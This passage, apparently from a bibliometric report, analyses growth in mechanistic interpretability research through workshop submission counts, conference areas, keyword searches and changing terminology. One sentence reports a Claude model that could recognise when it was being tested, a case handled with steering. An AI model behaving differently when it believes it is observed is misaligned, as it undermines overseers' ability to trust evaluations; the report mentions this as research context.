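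Even if all 657 interpretability papers in the LessWrong study dated from 2024 or later, the eight conferences it covers from then through ICML 2026 would average 82 each. ICML 2026 was probably above that average because the subject was growing, and the study's definition leaves out some work that the workshop would accept. A rough upper estimate is therefore that 150 papers accepted at ICML 2026 were also submitted to the workshop. Without them, the workshop would have received 651 submissions, and the doubling time would rise from 9.4 to 10.7 months since 2024 and from 6.4 to 8.3 months since August 2025. The rule could therefore explain some of the increase, but not most of it.

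All three editions allowed submissions that were under review at another conference. The 2025 call specifically welcomed papers under review for NeurIPS (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025), as did the 2026 call. Such papers make each total larger than the number of papers written only for the workshop. They distort estimates of growth only if their share of submissions changed, which is possible, as authors may have learned that they could send the same manuscript to a conference and the workshop.

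Page limits changed very little. The first edition took short papers of up to four pages and long papers of up to eight. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) opened its second call in July 2025, keeping the short format and raising the upper limit to nine pages. The main NeurIPS conference also had a nine-page limit that year, so authors could submit a NeurIPS paper without shortening it, which would have raised the 2025 count slightly. The four-page format probably affects the totals more, because a short paper on a preliminary result takes much less work than a conference paper. But it was available in both years, so it does not explain the growth between them.

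Authors had 40 days between the call and the deadline in 2025, and 30 days in 2026. The shorter notice, if it had any effect, would have reduced submissions in 2026. The organisers described the subject more broadly in 2025 than in 2024, which would tend to raise the 2025 count.

The count also depends on the host conference's size and its other workshops. NeurIPS has usually been larger than ICML, so more people already planning to attend might also submit a workshop paper. That would have raised the 2025 total, making growth look too fast before August 2025 and too slow afterwards. ICML 2025 also hosted Actionable Interpretability, which is not on the list of ICML 2026 workshops that Neu and Paquette published. Some authors who would have submitted there in 2026 probably chose the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop instead, which would raise its count even if the total amount of interpretability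 research stayed the same.

The time between deadlines has the opposite effect. Authors had almost 15 months to build up work before the 2025 deadline and less than nine before the next one, which should have made the 2026 total lower than it would have been after a full year. If everyone had saved up their papers for this workshop, the 2025 edition would have received about 22 papers for each month since the previous deadline and the 2026 edition about 94, a rise of more than fourfold, compared with 2.5-fold in the totals. The true effect is likely to be much smaller, because few authors wait that long when they can send a paper to another workshop or conference.

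Being the first edition could have raised or lowered the 2024 count, and it is harder to say which. With no previous workshop in the series, authors could submit work from several earlier years, provided no peer-reviewed venue had accepted it. But fewer people knew about the workshop, and some who did may have preferred an established venue. A new workshop usually becomes better known after a successful first year or two, so its recall rises even if the field does not grow. This may be the most important bias in the series, and the published figures do not allow a correction for it. It would help to survey the 2026 authors about whether they had work they could have submitted in 2024 and, if so, why they did not submit it.

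The change in eligibility, the workshop's growing reputation and the absence of Actionable Interpretability all made growth since 2024 look faster than it was, while the shorter gap made growth in the last interval look slower. Only the change in eligibility can be corrected for, and only roughly. The corrected doubling time is under 11 months, but that figure still includes low-effort work and multiple papers from the same authors.

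### Whether the subject has outgrown a workshop

In June 2026, when authors received their decisions, people asked whether mechanistic interpretability had become too big for a workshop. According to the programme chairs' analysis, two more doublings would bring about 3,200 submissions, roughly what ICLR received in 2022, and would make the workshop the size of a small conference. Submissions would reach that number around June 2027 at the most recent doubling rate, or around June 2028 at the rate before August 2025.

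The best argument for a separate conference is that workshop organisers control neither their space nor their place on the programme. They must reapply each time, and competition is increasing. ICML received about 150 workshop proposals in 2025 and 247 in 2026. In its call, ICML warned that first or perhaps second editions were more likely to succeed than long-running workshops, because it wanted to give new groups and themes a chance. Neu and Paquette say they decided on repeat editions case by case. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop was accepted even though this was its third edition and its second at ICML. A fourth or fifth application could well fail, even if many people want to submit papers.

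Demand for a new archival conference is smaller than the workshop's 801 submissions suggest, though nobody has measured by how much. A workshop paper can be four pages long, can be under review elsewhere, and in 2026 could already have been accepted at ICML. An archival conference would normally exclude papers under review or accepted elsewhere, and many authors would still prefer to publish at ICML or NeurIPS, which are better known. A non-archival conference would avoid these problems, but it would give authors less reason to travel to a separate event.

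The workshop also has an intellectual reason to stay beside a large conference. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno call mechanistic interpretability a "cross-cutting area", relevant to several topics at ICML. The first edition's organisers proposed bringing industry and academic researchers together, noting that the two groups often used different notation and terminology for related work. A separate conference might attract mainly people who already identify with the field, whereas researchers who study training methods or robustness can easily attend a workshop at ICML.

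Splitting the subject among several workshops could also deal with its size, and would suit the host conferences. ICML advises organisers to choose a specific question over a broad topic, and gives "AI Safety" as an example of a subject too general to stand out. Something like this may already be happening. NeurIPS (2026) lists 48 workshops for Sydney, the largest of its three sites for December 2026. The list has no Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, but it includes "Interpretability as a Science", on rigorous foundations for understanding language models, and workshops on using interpretable models in science and interpreting the behaviour of AI agents.

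A split would make the workshop's submission counts much harder to use as a measure of growth. If four workshops each received 300 papers, every count would be less than half the 2026 total even though submissions overall had risen by half. Adding the four counts together could include some papers more than once, because non-archival workshops often let authors present the same paper at several workshops. Moving to an archival conference would also make later counts hard to compare with earlier ones, because it would change which papers authors could submit.

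There is no announcement of a fourth edition in the programme chairs' analysis, and there does not seem to be one of a separate conference. A fourth edition's count would be easiest to compare with the 2026 figure if the workshop were again at ICML, with a May deadline and the same rule on accepted papers. About 1,900 submissions in May 2027 would match the average growth rate since 2024, while growth at the latest rate would give almost 3,000.

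## BlackboxNLP and the interpretability areas of large conferences

BlackboxNLP, the workshop on interpreting language models, is six years older than the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop and has grown far more slowly. It received 75 submissions for its first edition in 2018 and 99 for its eighth in 2025. At that rate, submissions take more than 17 years to double. Both workshops take papers on the internals of language models, so at least one of their submission counts is not a good measure of how fast that research is growing.

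The first BlackboxNLP workshop took place in 2018 at EMNLP, which along with ACL is one of the main conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, a report by the organisers (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019), says that more than 600 people at EMNLP signed up for the workshop. Roughly as many people attended the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which had more than four times as many submissions. The audience for this research was therefore already large in 2018, although far fewer people had a paper to present.

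### The series from 2018 to 2026

The ACL Anthology's *BlackboxNLP* page gives the number of items in each edition since 2019, but that number includes the front matter (the title pages, the organisers' message and the programme) as one item. The contents lists for 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2025 each have one paper fewer than the Anthology's number. The 2019 and 2024 volumes also have a separate entry for the volume itself, so their paper counts are probably one lower too.

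| Edition | Submissions | Anthology items | Papers in the proceedings | Extended abstracts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 75 | – | – | – |
| 2019 | – | 29 | 28 | – |
| 2020 | – | 33 | 32 | 9 |
| 2021 | – | 44 | 41 to 43 | 8 |
| 2022 | 76 | 38 | 37 | 13 |
| 2023 | 66 | 30 | 29 | 17 |
| 2024 | – | 36 | 35 | – |
| 2025 | 99 | 33 | 32 | 26 |

Removing the front matter does not fully correct the count for 2021. It reduces the Anthology's 44 items to 43, but BlackboxNLP (2021) accepted 41 archival papers, which leaves two items unexplained. For 2025, the 32 papers include 28 full papers accepted by BlackboxNLP (2025), three from a shared task (a competition in which several teams work on the same problem), and the organisers' report on the results.

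The organisers do not seem to have published submission totals for the other editions, including the one in Budapest in October 2026. BlackboxNLP (2020) identifies the last paper in the volume as submission number 70, so the 2020 workshop probably received about 70 submissions or a few more, unless authors withdrew some.

Submissions to BlackboxNLP fell from 76 in 2022 to 66 in 2023, then rose by half over the next two years, a rate that would double them in a little over three years. Full papers fell from 37 in 2022, as counted in BlackboxNLP's *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2022), to 29 in 2023 and 28 in 2025. All of the growth in accepted work came from extended abstracts, two-page papers that are left out of the proceedings, which doubled from 13 to 26. Measured by its papers in the Anthology, BlackboxNLP shrank by 13% between 2022 and 2025, although its submissions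 grew by 30%.

Stricter selection explains only a small part of that difference. The organisers accepted 66% of submissions in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 58% in 2025. At the 2022 rate, they would have accepted 65 submissions in 2025 instead of 57.

The 2026 total, if published, will also need adjusting, because BlackboxNLP added a track that year for papers of up to six pages that try to reproduce established interpretability results. The organisers note that such work is usually hard to publish, so the track may well attract papers that nobody would have submitted in 2025.

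### Archival publication

Authors who publish a full paper at BlackboxNLP can't also publish it at a large conference, whereas the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop is non-archival. BlackboxNLP's non-archival format allows two pages, which is enough to advertise a result but hardly enough to get detailed comments on it. An author who hopes to send a finished study to a large conference later therefore has a good reason to choose the newer workshop.

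Accepted non-archival work doubled while accepted archival work fell by a quarter, which fits this explanation. But BlackboxNLP has been archival since the series began, and a fixed rule more easily explains why a workshop is small than why it does not grow. For the rule to hold back growth, it must deter authors more than it used to, which would happen if interpretability papers became easier to publish at large conferences.

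BlackboxNLP (2022) did not allow dual submissions, meaning papers also under review elsewhere, to the archival track. BlackboxNLP (2023) allowed them, and submissions fell that year. If many authors had been staying away to avoid tying up a paper for two months, submissions should have risen. This is only weak evidence that few authors stayed away for that reason, because it covers a single year and the new rule removed only part of the burden. According to BlackboxNLP's *The Ninth Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2026), authors whose paper is accepted to the archival track must still withdraw it from the other venue.

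Archival status also attracts some authors. A doctoral student who needs publications may prefer an entry in the ACL Anthology to a poster that leaves no formal record. Nobody seems to have surveyed authors about this, so the rule may bring in nearly as many papers as it keeps out.

Growth in extended abstracts may not reflect new research either, because an abstract can summarise a conference paper that another count already includes. BlackboxNLP's *Last Call for Papers* (2024) allowed this even for papers forthcoming elsewhere. The organisers also select abstracts without double-blind review, which hides authors' and reviewers' names from each other. They do not divide the submission totals by format, so the number of extended abstracts among the 33 extra submissions between 2023 and 2025 is unknown.

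### Competition from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop

In August 2025, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's deadline fell one week after BlackboxNLP's. An author with one paper ready that month might have sent it only to the newer workshop, or kept working on it for another week and missed BlackboxNLP's deadline.

The newer workshop cannot explain the lack of growth in BlackboxNLP's earlier counts, because it did not exist before 2024. BlackboxNLP received almost the same number of submissions in 2022 as in 2018, and fewer in 2023. The clash of deadlines did not lead to a fall either, since BlackboxNLP's total for 2025 is the highest it has published.

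Competition could still have prevented a larger rise. If a tenth of the newer workshop's 320 submissions would otherwise have gone to BlackboxNLP, BlackboxNLP would have had 131 submissions and a doubling time of about nine years since 2018, which is faster than its actual growth but still far slower than the newer workshop's. Authors could also submit the same work to both, because the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop accepted papers under review elsewhere and BlackboxNLP allowed dual submissions if the other venue did.

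In 2026, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's deadline was in May, ten weeks before BlackboxNLP's on July 17. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop sent out its decisions in June, so authors had time to revise a rejected paper and submit it to BlackboxNLP. It probably rejected about 450 papers. If one in ten of them went to BlackboxNLP, they would add 45 submissions, nearly half of BlackboxNLP's 2025 total. A large rise in 2026 could therefore mean that the clash had reduced BlackboxNLP's submissions in 2025, or that BlackboxNLP was now receiving papers the other workshop had rejected. Comparing the titles submitted to both workshops would distinguish these explanations, but workshops rarely publish lists of rejected papers.

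### Absorption by the main conferences

A specialised workshop is most useful to authors when large conferences publish little on its subject. Once those conferences regularly accept such papers, authors have less reason to send their strongest work to a workshop. BlackboxNLP could then stay the same size or shrink because its subject had become mainstream.

BlackboxNLP's own programme offers some evidence of this. ACL and EMNLP publish a second tier of papers, called Findings, that reviewers consider sound but the conference does not select for its main programme. Researchers can present these papers at BlackboxNLP, which hosted 11 in 2021 and 28 in 2022. BlackboxNLP's *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2023) puts the number for that year at 19, although the workshop's programme lists 24. In 2022, the workshop hosted three Findings papers for every four in its own proceedings.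 Some of those 28 would probably have been BlackboxNLP papers if Findings had not existed.

BlackboxNLP was already hosting Findings papers in 2020, but its own proceedings grew in 2021 to the largest in the series. If Findings did take papers away from the workshop, the effect took a year or two to show.

Since at least its 2022 call for papers (BlackboxNLP, 2022), BlackboxNLP has let authors submit a paper together with reviews it has already received through the ACL conferences' shared reviewing system. A paper that EMNLP rejects can therefore go to the workshop without a new round of reviewing, so the number of papers the workshop receives depends partly on how many interpretability papers EMNLP rejects.

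The counts from machine learning conferences are much larger than BlackboxNLP's. In the LessWrong study, at least 442 interpretability papers appeared at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between the start of 2024 and ICML 2026, under a definition that leaves out most explainable AI. BlackboxNLP's 2024 and 2025 proceedings contain 67 papers. Khanbayov and Kurban's count for "mechanistic interpretability" alone reached 100 in 2025, more than three times the number of full papers at BlackboxNLP that year.

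We can conclude from these figures that the main conferences now publish most of the reviewed work, but not that the work moved there from BlackboxNLP, because many of the authors may be newcomers who never considered an NLP workshop. The best test would be to trace where everyone who published at BlackboxNLP between 2018 and 2022 has since published interpretability papers. This would not be difficult, because the names are all in the Anthology, but nobody seems to have published such an analysis.

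### Counting papers by conference area

Counting papers by conference area is a more direct way to measure absorption. Authors choose a primary area for each paper from a list drawn up by the programme chairs, who use it to find suitable reviewers. ACL and EMNLP have an area for interpretability and the analysis of NLP models, and ICLR has one called "interpretability and explainable AI". This count needs no search terms and includes each paper only once. However, there does not seem to be a consistent yearly series of submissions and acceptances for these areas, and anyone who compiled one would have to deal with several breaks.

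The first difficulty is that authors are likely to pick the area where they expect the most sympathetic reviewers. A paper that uses sparse autoencoders to stop a model from inventing facts could go under interpretability, safety, or language models in general, and its authors' choice can change from one year to the next without any change in the research. A count by area also misses work in which interpretability is the second theme, because each paper has only one primary area.

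Organisers also rename and divide areas. In 2023, ICLR put interpretability in a broad area on the social aspects of machine learning, together with fairness, privacy and safety. In 2024 the nearest match was "visualization or interpretation of learned representations", and the current name arrived in 2025. An author with a new version of SHAP, a method that scores inputs without examining a model's representations, would have had little reason to choose the 2024 area, but the 2025 name describes the paper exactly. The count could therefore rise in 2025 even if the number of papers written stayed the same. To correct for this, someone would have to read a sample of papers from both years, including papers filed under other areas, and classify them all by one definition.

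Another problem in turning counts into shares is choosing what to divide by. The ACL conferences now use a shared system called ACL Rolling Review. Authors submit a paper to a common pool for review, then decide after seeing the reviews whether to "commit" it to a particular conference, which accepts or rejects it. NAACL's *Main Conference Review Process* (2022) reports that ACL's North American conference accepted 442 papers. That was 41% of the 1,073 committed papers, but only 22% of the roughly 2,000 reviewed. The conference also accepted 209 papers for Findings, which brought the share of committed papers accepted to 61%.

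An area's share of a conference also depends on whether the count uses reviewed or committed papers. Suppose that 100 of those 2,000 papers were on interpretability and that 80 of the 100 were later committed. The area would then make up 5% of reviewed papers and about 7.5% of committed papers. A series that switched from reviewed to committed papers would show the area's share growing by half in a single year. This matters particularly around ACL (2024), the first year in which all of the ACL conferences used Rolling Review.

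The conferences have also grown quickly. ACL received 3,429 submissions in 2020, more than twice as many as in 2018, so an interpretability area would have had to double over that period just to keep its share. BlackboxNLP received about 75 submissions in 2018 and apparently about 70 in 2020. It seems far more likely that interpretability authors were submitting their papers to other venues than that interpretability became a much smaller part of NLP in those two years.

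### A hand-made list for ICLR 2025

Alice Rigg compiled a spreadsheet of interpretability papers submitted to ICLR 2025 by searching for ten terms and skimming about 4,000 titles. The terms included "mechanistic", "mechanism", "interpretable", "feature", "sparse" and "sae" (sparse autoencoder). Rigg listed "grokking", "manifold" and "explainability" as terms to search later. The spreadsheet lists well over 120 papers, so even this incomplete, personal selection from one conference is larger than BlackboxNLP's total for 2025.

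Rigg skimmed 4,000 titles to find a few hundred papers at most, which implies that the raw search had very low precision. Words such as "feature" and "sparse" occur throughout machine learning, often in papers that do not explain how a model works. The exact precision is unknown because Rigg kept titles that seemed interesting and will have missed some papers that belonged to the field.

Reading the titles did not remove every error. Of the first 97 papers on the list, Rigg later marked 8 as "not interp". Some were easy to exclude, such as one on reconstructing what people see from recordings of their brain activity and another on music recommendation. Other papers were harder to classify, and anyone counting papers has to decide whether to include them. Rigg gave the same label to a paper on "lines of thought" in large language models, though another reader might well have counted it. Rigg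 also commented "not interp" on a paper about gradient routing, which trains a network so that particular abilities sit in particular parts of it, but gave the paper one of the higher scores for interest.

A simpler title search would miss most of the other 89 papers. Only 4 of their titles contain the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", and only 13 contain the word "interpretability". "Sparse autoencoder" finds 16. Searching for both "interpretability" and "sparse autoencoder" finds 27, or 30%. An interpretability researcher would recognise the rest from titles like *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, on how language models do sums, or *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, but a keyword filter would miss them. These percentages overstate how much of the whole field a title search would find, because the list came from keyword searches and leaves out papers that didn't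 match Rigg's terms.

A keyword count can also quickly become tied to one method. In 2025, a search for "sparse autoencoder" would have found more of these papers than a search for the name of the field did. If researchers moved on to another tool, that count would fall even if they published just as many papers.

Rigg's comments give two other reasons not to treat every submission as new research. Rigg marked 12 of the first 97 papers as reposts, apparently because the work had already appeared elsewhere, and described one of them as a year old. The organisers desk-rejected two of the 97, including one of the reposts, before any reviewer read them. Both kinds of paper count as submissions to ICLR 2025.

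### Restriction to language processing

BlackboxNLP's calls for papers are limited to research on interpreting NLP models, whereas the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop accepts work on any neural network. Rigg's list gives a rough idea of how much that restriction excludes. Going by their titles, at least 15 of its 89 papers (about one in six) deal with images, games, biology or other non-language data, such as heart recordings and vehicle routes. A few more are general theory, which may or may not fit BlackboxNLP's scope.

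Even if a third of all interpretability papers fell outside BlackboxNLP's scope, removing the restriction would have raised its 2025 total only from 99 to about 150. The workshop also applies the restriction more loosely than its call for papers suggests. In 2025 it accepted a paper on speech translation and an abstract about text-to-image models, and in 2022 it published a study of the image generator DALLE-2.

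A fixed restriction on a workshop's scope would slow its growth only if research outside that scope were growing faster than research inside it. Language models have been the fastest-growing subject in machine learning for several years, so a workshop that specialises in them should have benefited. The scope may still matter informally, because researchers who do not consider themselves NLP researchers may not plan to attend EMNLP, whatever the call for papers says. There is no published figure for how many authors this affects.

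The two remaining explanations, archival publication and absorption, probably work together. An archival workshop competes with the main conferences for finished papers, since each paper can appear in only one of them, and it loses more papers as the conferences become more open to interpretability work. A non-archival workshop can show the same papers before or after a conference publishes them. On this account, BlackboxNLP's full papers are partly those that the large conferences have not taken, so their number could fall because interpretability is doing well. This would also explain why the growth at BlackboxNLP was in extended abstracts, which do not prevent the work from being published elsewhere.

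### Newer interpretability workshops

Researchers outside NLP have started their own workshops. The computer vision conference CVPR hosted one in June 2025, and CVPR's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025) lists 11 papers in its proceedings. Several use methods familiar from language models, including two that train sparse autoencoders on vision models and one that applies a technique for reading a language model's intermediate layers to image-processing networks. Few of these papers would have fitted BlackboxNLP's call for papers, so they add to the field's total without affecting BlackboxNLP's count.

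INTERPLAY, a workshop at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), overlaps almost completely with BlackboxNLP. INTERPLAY Workshop's *Accepted Papers* lists at least 18, nearly all on the internals of language models. One probes 16 old and new models for information about word forms, a kind of study BlackboxNLP has published since it began. Yonatan Belinkov and Martin Tutek, two of BlackboxNLP's organisers for 2026, co-wrote another. Since even BlackboxNLP's organisers present work at INTERPLAY, BlackboxNLP's submission total cannot reliably measure how much its community produces.

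BlackboxNLP accepted 46 papers and abstracts in 2023 and 57 in 2025, an increase of 24%. Adding the papers from the CVPR workshop and INTERPLAY raises the 2025 total to at least 86, which is 87% more than the 2023 figure. The number of distinct papers may be slightly lower, because an extended abstract at BlackboxNLP can describe work that its authors also presented elsewhere.

This sum is also biased because it adds workshops that have started since 2023 but ignores any that have stopped. Interpretability workshops start and stop with each year's round of proposals, as Actionable Interpretability did at ICML. A fair total for 2023 would have to include the workshops that existed then and have since stopped, which are harder to find than current ones.

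## Changing vocabulary and relabelled explainable-AI work

Every count in the previous sections depends on wording, whether in a search term, the name of a conference area or the description in a call for papers. When usage changes, a count can rise or fall even if the research itself does not change. People may apply a term to work it used to exclude, replace one name with another for the same activity, or relabel their work by presenting an existing kind of research under a newer field's name.

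### Four senses of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways in which researchers use the word.

| Sense | What counts as mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that explains a network through causal mechanisms inside it |
| Broad technical | Any work that describes a network's weights or activations |
| Narrow cultural | Any work from the community that grew up around the term |
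| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models |

The 2022 work on induction heads fits the narrow technical sense. Given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict that "B" comes next. Researchers explained this by components that work together, some of which look for earlier appearances of "A" while others attend to whatever followed. A study that only feeds in sentences and checks the answers does not meet this definition because it does not look inside the model. A study that only correlates activations with inputs also fails because it does not test causation. Some researchers want an even stricter rule, under which an explanation must cover the whole causal path from input to output. Most early mechanistic work would fail that rule, including the work on induction heads, which does not explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern.

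Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to separate the analysis of circuits (groups of components that together perform a task) from saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's output. Finding a circuit requires looking inside the network, and people soon used the term for any inspection of a model's internals, often with no claim about causes. Later, researchers in the mechanistic community took up gradient-based attribution, the technique behind many saliency maps, so the term now covers work closely related to what it was meant to exclude.

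Papers that are mechanistic in the cultural senses are much harder to count. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, wrote in a 2022 guide that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic. This method copies an internal value from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. But he did not count ROME, a technique for editing facts stored in a model, even though ROME uses activation patching. A search of titles and abstracts cannot apply a definition like that. Saphra and Wiegreffe had to consider the lead authors' backgrounds and professional networks to sort papers into the two communities.

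As the term's meaning widens, growth looks too fast under either definition. Counts include more papers in later years that fall outside the narrow technical definition, and they miss earlier papers on the internals of models that fit the broad definition but did not use the term. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka link the notable growth in their Scopus counts since 2020 to the introduction of the term.

### Definitions in the calls for papers

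The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop began with a fairly narrow definition of its subject. In 2024 the organisers described it as "reverse engineering the algorithms implemented by neural networks". They also asked whether it could win a "fair fight" against "strong non-mechanistic baselines" such as representation engineering, which reads and adjusts how a model represents a concept without necessarily working out the algorithm behind it.

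A year later, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop invited any work that improved researchers' ability to "use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". A representation engineering paper could easily fit that description. The workshop then promised "an expansive view" of what would further the field, and its 2026 call covered all aspects of mechanistic interpretability.

The change in practice was probably smaller than the change in wording. The 2024 organisers would consider any paper whose authors argued convincingly that it advanced the field. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop advertised an "Expanded Scope" in August 2025, but the 2024 call had already welcomed the tools, datasets, educational materials and position pieces it listed. The main additions were replications and critiques. The 2024 boundary was also inconsistent. The call named representation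 engineering as non-mechanistic, but it cited activation addition, a similar method that steers a model by adding a vector to its activations, among the techniques "from mechanistic interpretability".

By 2026, many people had accepted the wider meaning of "mech interp". According to *what did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023*, a LessWrong post, the term now means any technique that uses a model's internals to understand, explain or predict its behaviour. The original reverse-engineering project is now called "ambitious mech interp". One reader doubted that anyone would use the term for linear probes, and another replied with a link to the posters from the 2026 workshop.

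That exchange suggests a simple test. The accepted papers from 2024 and the posters from 2026 are public, so someone could check each one against the 2024 definition. If 90% of the 2024 papers fitted it but only 60% of the 2026 papers did, the growth factor for fitting papers would be a third smaller than for all papers. Nobody seems to have done this, and it would not show how many rejected submissions fitted.

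Linzen (2018), in *29.2149, Calls*, announced the first edition of BlackboxNLP to a linguistics mailing list with seven topics, none of which used the word "mechanistic". The topics included decoding information from a network's intermediate representations, testing networks on simplified or formal languages, and borrowing methods from neuroscience and computer vision. The 2025 proceedings list 15 topics, with mechanistic interpretability first. Six of the original seven remain in some form, but the study of a network's responses to strategically chosen inputs has no clear successor.

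BlackboxNLP changed its 2025 topic list during the year. The call for papers listed 12 topics, beginning with explanation methods such as saliency, followed by mechanistic interpretability. By the time the proceedings appeared, the organisers had added model steering, reasoning processes and model failures.

BlackboxNLP had been open to almost any analysis of a language model's internals since 2018, so naming mechanistic interpretability probably brought in few papers that were previously out of scope. The newer workshop started with a narrower definition and had more room to widen it. This could explain a small part of the difference in growth rates, although the 2024 catch-all limits how much.

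The new topic did not change how authors titled their papers either. None of the 32 titles in the 2025 proceedings contains the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", and only one contains "mechanistic". At least 12 others mention circuits, sparse autoencoders, steering, neurons or knowledge editing.

### Names that keyword counts miss or gain

Probing has had at least four names. BlackboxNLP's report on its 2018 edition lists "decoding" alongside the three that Belinkov and Glass gave. The number of papers that use the term "diagnostic classifier" could therefore fall to zero while researchers train as many probes as ever. Probing is also older than the term "mechanistic interpretability", but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that researchers now often classify it as mechanistic.

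Activation patching has even more related terms. The 2024 workshop call groups it with interchange interventions, causal tracing, path patching and causal scrubbing. These all intervene inside the model to find out what matters to its output, but they are not exact synonyms. Path patching, for example, tests particular connections between components. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first use of activation patching on neural networks to two papers from 2020, one of which is titled *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. A title search for "patching", "mechanistic" or "interpretability" would miss that paper.

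Causal abstraction raises a similar problem. It is a theory of when a simple causal model can faithfully stand in for a more detailed one, such as a neural network. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka include work on it from 2020 and 2023 among the milestones of mechanistic interpretability, but an author can describe such work entirely in the vocabulary of causal models. Steering also has several names, including "steering vectors", "activation addition" and "representation engineering". "Model biology" is a newer name for the close, qualitative study of a model's internals, which the 2024 call described as "biologically-inspired analysis".

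Some new names refer to neighbouring research areas. *CogInterp*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, uses "Cognitive Interpretability" for the study of processes between a model's observable behaviour and its detailed mechanisms. Its organisers want to bring in methods from cognitive science, so some of its papers will be new work and others could have gone to an existing interpretability workshop.

The turn to "pragmatic" interpretability in late 2025 could affect counts more, because it changes the methods as well as the name. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on concrete tasks. The team advises researchers to begin with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing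 or reading a model's written reasoning, and to try something more complicated only if those fail, an approach it calls "method minimalism". For example, Nanda (2025) reported in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better than more complex methods when Anthropic researchers were dealing with a Claude model that could recognise when it was being tested.

A paper that relies on prompts and written reasoning may never mention "mechanistic interpretability", even if it comes from a team with that name. In a companion post, Google DeepMind names one of the new research areas "Science of Misalignment", which covers investigating why a model took a harmful action. If other groups do the same, the keyword count could fall even though the same people are doing just as much work on closely related problems.

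The definition of "mechanistic" determines whether that fall would be an error. A study that never looks inside the model isn't mechanistic in either technical sense, so a count of mechanistic work should leave it out. A steering study is mechanistic in the broad technical sense, so a count using that sense should include it whatever its label. The people involved also draw the boundary differently. The LessWrong post cites Google DeepMind's vision as an example of what "mech interp" now means, but the team wrote that its scope "includes much non-mech interp work".

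The workshop may continue to receive papers that a keyword search would miss. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the 2026 programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches, so researchers on both sides had a reason to submit.

When one name replaces another, counting only the old name understates growth, and counting only the new one overstates it. Searching for both fixes this if the searcher knows both. The taxonomy behind *Mechanist*, which sorts studies by what they examine, their application and their method of analysis, should be less affected by new names, though applying it takes far more work than a phrase search.

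### Older methods under the mechanistic name

Many methods that now count as mechanistic have close precedents. The table draws mainly on the histories by Saphra and Wiegreffe and by Barez and colleagues.

| Earlier work | Later work in mechanistic interpretability | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic classifiers (2016–2018) | Sparse probing (2023) | The probe may use only a few neurons, which helps locate the information |
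| Nudging a network's hidden states (2018) | Activation steering (2023) | Researchers use it to control large models |
| Causal mediation analysis (2020) | Activation patching and path patching (2022 onwards) | Researchers use it to search for whole circuits |
| Sparse coding (1996 onwards) and sparse word embeddings (2018) | Sparse autoencoders (2023) | Researchers train them on a language model's activations |
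| Saliency maps (2014 onwards) | Gradient-based attribution inside the model (2023–2024) | The scores can apply to internal components as well as inputs |
| Extracting simple automata from recurrent networks (1992–1996) | Circuit discovery in language models (2023–2025) | The networks are much larger and of a different design |

Steering has a particularly close precedent from 2018, when Giulianelli and colleagues won the best paper award at the first BlackboxNLP workshop for a study of how a language model keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural. They trained a diagnostic classifier to read this from the model's internal state. Where the classifier was wrong, they adjusted the state to make the classifier more likely to be right, and the model's own predictions improved. They looked inside the model and intervened on what they found, so the study would pass the two tests that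 Barez and colleagues apply, but a search for "mechanistic interpretability" would miss it.

Few of these precedents come from explainable AI in the usual sense. Saliency does, but probing and neuron analysis come mainly from language research, and sparse coding developed separately. Other explainable-AI methods have kept their names. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a decision back through a network to the inputs behind it, appeared at BlackboxNLP in 2018, and a 2025 paper at the same workshop tests it on modern language models under its usual abbreviation, LRP.

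Relabelling inflates a count of research activity only when researchers would have produced much the same paper anyway and have only changed what they call it. A paper is not relabelled just because similar work came before it. In 2023, language researchers complained publicly that newcomers were reinventing their methods. Yonatan Belinkov wrote that one paper on controlling models through their representations "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Such a paper may be less original than it appears, but it is still an additional paper, and the count should include it.

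Even a little relabelling would matter, because the older field is so much larger. If just 1% of the explainable-AI papers that Web of Science lists for 2024 had used the label "mechanistic interpretability" instead, the count for the newer field would have nearly doubled. The explainable-AI count would have fallen by about 20 papers, too few to notice. Relabelling therefore makes the newer field's growth look much too fast and the older field's slightly too slow. It does not affect a search that includes both names.

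The boundary between mechanistic interpretability and explainable AI is disputed, so authors can change labels without misdescribing their work. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) treats mechanistic interpretability as a branch of explainable AI that is post-hoc (it explains a model after training) and model-specific (it needs access to the model's internals). Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify it the same way. In the newsletter post *what is mechanistic interpretability*, the writer wonders where the term came from if the field is "only" model-specific interpretability.

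Some definitions of mechanistic interpretability exclude explainable AI. In Manifund's *the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision*, the organisers promise analyses that go beyond "traditional post-hoc explanations". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a definition that excludes concept-based interpretability, which explains models through concepts people already use. A paper on concepts inside an image classifier could therefore count as mechanistic in one survey but not in another.

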